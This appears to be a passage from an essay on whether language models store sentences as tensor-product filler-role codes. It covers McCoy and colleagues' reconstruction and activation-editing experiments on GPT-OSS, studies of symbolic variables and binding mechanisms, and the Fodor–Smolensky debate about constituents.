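A language model has an activation vector for every word in every layer, so it isn't obvious where to look for the code of a sentence. McCoy and colleagues used the vectors at the full stop, the first point where the whole sentence is available. They studied seven models, including GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B, at five layers each.

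To check that the full stop's vector encodes the whole sentence, researchers trained a separate network to reconstruct the words from that vector alone. It was always right for simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet". It usually reconstructed exactly more than 85% of lists of three to five nouns and more than 50% of sentences with varied grammar.

McCoy and colleagues then fed the formula's vectors to the same network. With roles for subject, verb and object, the network reconstructed every simple sentence. For lists, bidirectional roles did about as well as the models' own vectors, and for the complex sentences they often did much better. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, accuracy was 0.71 with the model's own vectors and 0.96 with the formula's. McCoy and colleagues infer that the model has a noisy version of a symbolic code and that the formula removes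 the noise.

Part of the explanation is that the formula receives the correct words and positions as its input, so it can restore information that the model's vector has lost. But the reconstructing network had learned only from the models' vectors, so it could not have decoded the formula's cleaner ones unless the two kinds of vector shared a format.

The format was less grammatical than one might expect. Roles based on a word's syntactic position did clearly worse than bidirectional roles, even when the researchers trained the reconstructing network to produce a grammatical analysis.

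### Replacing the states of GPT-OSS

These results don't show whether the language model uses the information that an outside network can read from a full stop. To test this, McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-OSS six tasks: arithmetic such as 7 + −6 × 3, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and turning sentences into the passive, the present tense or a question. They replaced the model's activation vectors for the whole problem, in all 25 layers, and let it write the answer. They kept the original vectors only for the instructions and examples that were the same every time.

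Under the best scheme, each word's vector encodes that word and every earlier one, with roles specific to the task. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector for "poet" would contain "spy" in the role "subject noun, as seen from the object noun". Accuracy with this scheme stayed within 2.36 percentage points of GPT-OSS's own on every task. Schemes in which each vector encoded only its own word did worse, so the vectors seem to combine several filler-role pairs.

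### Editing one part of a state

If a state is a sum of such pairs, we can change one pair and leave the others alone. To turn "cats chase dogs" into "mice chase dogs", we subtract the matrix for cats-as-subject and add the one for mice-as-subject, using (0, 2) for "mice". The rows change from (3, 1) and (4, −2) to (1, −1) and (5, −1). All four numbers are different, but reading out the object still gives (1, 3), the vector for "dogs".

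McCoy and colleagues made 31 types of edit in GPT-OSS, and the model gave the intended answer 90.3% of the time on average. For example, changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. Other edits kept the word but changed its role. For instance, moving an adjective from the object to the subject could make the model respond to "The economists stopped the polite tourists" as if the economists had been polite. In the present-tense task, such edits worked for 98% of adjectives and 95.8% of relative clauses. Moving a relative clause could also require a verb to change from singular to plural, and the model usually made the change.

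Perhaps these edits only moved words along the line. To find out, McCoy and colleagues compared two edits that both moved "popular" from fifth place to eighth:

- "The dancer behind the **popular** tutor recognizes the librarian" became "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the **popular** librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the **popular** tutor behind the librarian" became "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the **popular** librarian".

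Edits that matched the sentence's structure succeeded 94–100% of the time, while swapped edits succeeded at most 7% of the time for sentences like these. If only linear position mattered, the vector for either edit would have worked in both sentences. For sentences with relative clauses, though, some swapped edits worked more than half the time. GPT-OSS therefore distinguishes grammatical positions, but not always sharply.

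### Combinations the formula has never seen

A good fit still doesn't show that "cats" is the same item in both roles, because the formula is flexible enough to fit an unrelated vector for each pair of word and role. McCoy and colleagues showed this by testing DISCOVER on two artificial networks whose codes they knew. It fitted both almost perfectly, although one used true tensor products and the other had a separate random vector for every letter in every position.

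The researchers distinguished the two networks by withholding some pairs while fitting the formula. For example, they left out every C in third place. The formula could then predict the code for C in third place only if the network built that code from the same parts as its codes for other pairs. The prediction succeeded for the network with true tensor products but failed for the other.

Trained networks mostly passed this test. The baseline assumed placing all the familiar pairs correctly and guessing the rest. With three unseen pairs, three letters can fill three slots in six ways, so a guess would be right one time in six. The formula beat this baseline for all the letter networks except interleaving transformers, for the full stops in nearly every layer of the seven language models, and for GPT-OSS on five of its six tasks.

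Arithmetic was the exception, with 43% accuracy on the examples used to tune the method with two unseen pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-OSS may encode numbers differently depending on where they occur, or the roles chosen for arithmetic may be wrong. The full-stop results also relied on a penalty that discourages the formula from using more dimensions than it needs. In three models used for tuning, accuracy on unseen pairs was zero without the penalty and 86–90% with it.

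This result matters most for comparing networks with classical symbols, because it shows that the same filler recurs in different structures. However, although these combinations were new to the formula, the language models' training data probably included them. The test therefore shows how a network codes combinations it was trained on, and the network may still fail with new ones. In a 2020 study by Kim and Linzen, networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject often made mistakes when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may produce a systematic code only for the combinations it covers.

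### What would follow for other methods

Zhang and McCoy argue that several standard tools of interpretability work *because* networks have this structure. They fitted the formula to simple sentences with a subject, a verb and an object, and derived each tool from it:

- *Vector analogies.* If two sentences differ only in their subject, everything else cancels when we subtract one from the other. The difference is then the same for any two sentences with the same change of subject.
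- *Linear probes.* Reading out a filler takes only multiplication and addition, so the formula provides a probe for each role without further training. These probes were about as accurate as trained ones.
- *Sparse autoencoders.* A dictionary with one item for each pair, such as cats-as-subject, rebuilt the activations nearly as well as a trained dictionary.
- *Activation patching*, which copies a state from one run of a model into another. Edits calculated from the formula had almost the same effects as real copies, with correlations above 0.999 in three language models.

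If this is right, an autoencoder feature can be a compound, and two features might share the filler "cats" even though the dictionary lists them as unrelated. That would be another reason not to treat dictionary items as basic units.

But most of these derivations need only a sum of pairs. Analogies and patching would work equally well if cats-as-subject and cats-as-object had unrelated vectors. The probes are better evidence because they use one set of word vectors for every role. The formula also fit language models less closely, accounting for somewhat over 60% of the variance in their activations, compared with over 90% in models trained to produce sentence vectors.

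### Variables that stand for words

A classical system needs both a way to store symbols and processes that operate on them. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for such processes in Llama 3 70B. They gave it sequences of arbitrary words, such as "cup lamp cup, tree fork tree, shoe bird", where the next word should be "shoe" because the pattern is ABA. The model was right 95% of the time.

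The researchers traced the answer through three groups of *attention heads*, the components of a transformer that carry information from one word's position to another:

1. Early heads compare the words within each example and mark the third one as an A or a B, depending on which earlier word it repeats.
2. Heads in the middle layers use these marks to predict that the next item is an A.
3. Later heads look up which word is the A in the unfinished example, and produce "shoe".

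The researchers tested the first two groups with pairs of prompts in which an example ended with the same word, but that word was an A in one prompt and a B in the other. Copying the heads' outputs between the prompts pushed the model towards the answer for the other rule, so the outputs carried the variable and not just the word. When the researchers disabled the heads in any of the three groups, starting with the most influential heads, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Disabling other heads in the same layers had no such effect until almost all of them were disabled.

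Looking up the word a variable stands for is a basic operation of symbolic computing. But the outputs of the first two groups retained some information about the particular words, so the variables are not completely abstract. Yang and colleagues suggest this may explain why the content of a problem can affect how well language models reason about its form.

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks on the same kind of task to see when such variables appear. They measured how often swapping the average state for A with the average state for B made a network follow the opposite rule. This "flip rate" was near zero after training on 200 different examples and 100% with 100,000 or more. Feedforward networks, which have no attention heads, also reached 100%, so the variables don't depend on the transformer's design.

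In another experiment, every word appeared only as an A or only as a B during training. The networks still did almost perfectly on new examples of this kind, but the flip rate fell from 98% to nearly zero. They had apparently learned which words were As. When the vocabulary was small, such networks failed on inputs that reversed the words' roles. Shea's argument for content starts from correct answers to new inputs, but whether such answers show that a network uses variables depends on how the new inputs differ from the training inputs.

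Li and Webb also reproduced only the first of the three groups of heads. Their transformers applied the rule by gradually rotating the activation vector across layers, so even closely related networks may process a variable differently.

### Shortcuts and mixtures

Some networks combine a general mechanism with cruder ones. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer on 17-line programs that assign values to letters. If a program contains k = 2, j = k and w = j, the model has to trace w back to 2 and ignore the irrelevant lines. Accuracy stayed near 12% at first, then jumped to 56% when the model learned to answer with a number from the first or second line. Much later, it learned to follow the chains of assignments, and accuracy rose above 99.9%.

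The finished model kept the shortcut. When the answer was on the first line of a program with a longer chain, its value went straight to the output in an early layer. Otherwise, the value mostly passed along the chain from one letter to the next. The general mechanism overrode the shortcut only where the shortcut would fail. The model's answers are nearly those of a perfect symbolic machine, but its inner workings are less uniform than a programmer would make them.

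Full-sized language models also use several mechanisms to bind words together. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, gave models lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", followed by a question about one person. They copied the state at the end of the question from a run on a different list, in which Ann came second and loved pie, and the question was about Ann. The model's new answer for the original list could then reveal what the copied state contained:

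- "Jam" means that it contained a *position*, the second in the list.
- "Ale" means that it contained the *name* Ann, which the model looked up again in the original list.
- "Pie" means that it contained a *pointer* to the answer itself.

Earlier studies, mostly of short lists, had favoured position as the explanation. With 20 pairs or triples in the list, position explained the answers well only near the beginning and end. In the middle, it explained about 20% of the answers, and many of the others were items close to the right position. Predictions based on all three mechanisms had a similarity of 0.95, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the probabilities a small Gemma model gave its answers. Predictions based on position alone scored 0.44, lower than the roughly 0.50 scored by treating every item as equally likely. The same mixture of mechanisms appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

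In a classical memory, an item's address works equally well wherever the item is in a list. A position that is hard to distinguish from its neighbours doesn't meet this standard. Lookup by name comes closer, but the models combine it with the other mechanisms and weight each according to where the item occurs. So language models bind words together, but not through a single, purely symbolic scheme.

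### What a good fit leaves open

McCoy and colleagues supply the roles themselves. For the grammatical tasks, their program labels each word with a role, such as "adjective of the object", before they fit the formula. GPT-OSS had to identify these roles without the labels, which is a large part of understanding a sentence. The results concern how the model stores the roles, not how it identifies them. This limitation is not permanent, since in an earlier version of the method a program found the roles.

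A successful fit also shows only that the formula includes everything the network needs for the task. The formula may include information that the network doesn't represent. For example, if the network records a letter's position only from the left, a formula with bidirectional roles will still fit perfectly, because it doesn't have to depend on the position from the right. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest removing parts of the formula until the fit gets worse.

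The structure of a vector also doesn't show how the network computed it. Standard networks have no tensor product operation, and McCoy and colleagues don't claim that the networks perform one. Other proposed codes for structure in vectors bind fillers to roles by different operations, but they are all special cases of the tensor product formula, so a good fit to that formula doesn't distinguish between them.

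The feedforward letter network has part of the structure before training because it begins by joining the vectors for its letters end to end. The result is a tensor product, with the role (1, 0, 0, …) for the first slot, (0, 1, 0, …) for the second, and so on. The first layer's weights preserve this form whatever their values are, and only the nonlinear function that follows can disturb it. As with Kolen's clusters, we would need to compare trained and random versions of each network to know how much of the code came from learning.

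Still, the formula is much more restrictive than the flexible mappings that Sutter and colleagues used to match almost any algorithm to a network. If roles are counted from the left, for instance, it requires that code(Q M Z) − code(Q S) + code(V S) = code(V M Z). Many reasonable role schemes failed, and the successful ones predicted the effects of edits that were not used to fit them.

### Are the parts really there?

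Fodor and McLaughlin objected that the parts of a tensor product representation have no effects of their own. A perfect fit would not answer this objection. The word "cats" in a written sentence can have such effects. In the example above, the network is in the state with rows 3, 1 and 4, −2. We can calculate that this state is the sum of the matrix for cats-as-subject, with rows 2, 2 and 1, 1, and another matrix, but only the sum exists in the network, so only the sum can cause anything. Fodor and McLaughlin concluded that tensor products can't explain systematicity as classical symbols do.

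We can also divide the sum in other ways. For example, the same state is (3, 4) ⊗ (1, 0) plus (1, −2) ⊗ (0, 1), and this matrix alone gives no reason to treat "cats" and "dogs" as its parts rather than (3, 4) and (1, −2).

In his replies during the 1990s, Smolensky largely accepted that the activations and weights are the only causes, and that the parts have no separate effects. But he held that the parts explain *which* function the network computes. Suppose a unit in the next layer adds up the first row. It receives 3 + 1 = 4 from "cats chase dogs". Cats-as-subject contributes 2 + 2 = 4, and dogs-as-object contributes 1 − 1 = 0. The unit still receives 4 if we replace the dogs with mice, but it receives 0 if we replace the cats with mice. Its input depends on the subject and not on the object, and we can't say this without mentioning the parts.

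The experiments on GPT-OSS strengthen this answer by showing the same in a network nobody designed to have such parts. Changing the part that supposedly represents the subject changes the model's answer in the way a different subject would. The parts therefore make a difference to behaviour, by the same standard that made redness a cause of the pigeon's peck, even though every edit acts on whole vectors. The tests with unseen pairs also help with the problem of how to divide the sum. The vector for "cats" recurs wherever cats are mentioned, whereas the vector (3, 4) is not the code for any word and would not help predict the next sentence.

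A strict classicist can still insist that a constituent must be physically present, and editing a network cannot establish that it is. This requirement is now harder to justify, because it was mainly meant to explain how structure could affect what a system does.

Smolensky holds that networks only approximate symbol systems, a view he calls *limitivism*. Newtonian mechanics similarly describes large objects well, although quantum mechanics governs their particles. McCoy and colleagues cite the 90.3% success rate of their edits as support, since a true symbol system would respond correctly every time. That figure is hard to interpret because an edit can also fail when the researchers have chosen the wrong roles or fitted the formula imperfectly. The traces of particular words in Llama 3's variables and the blurred positions in long lists are better evidence that the symbols in language models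 are only approximate.
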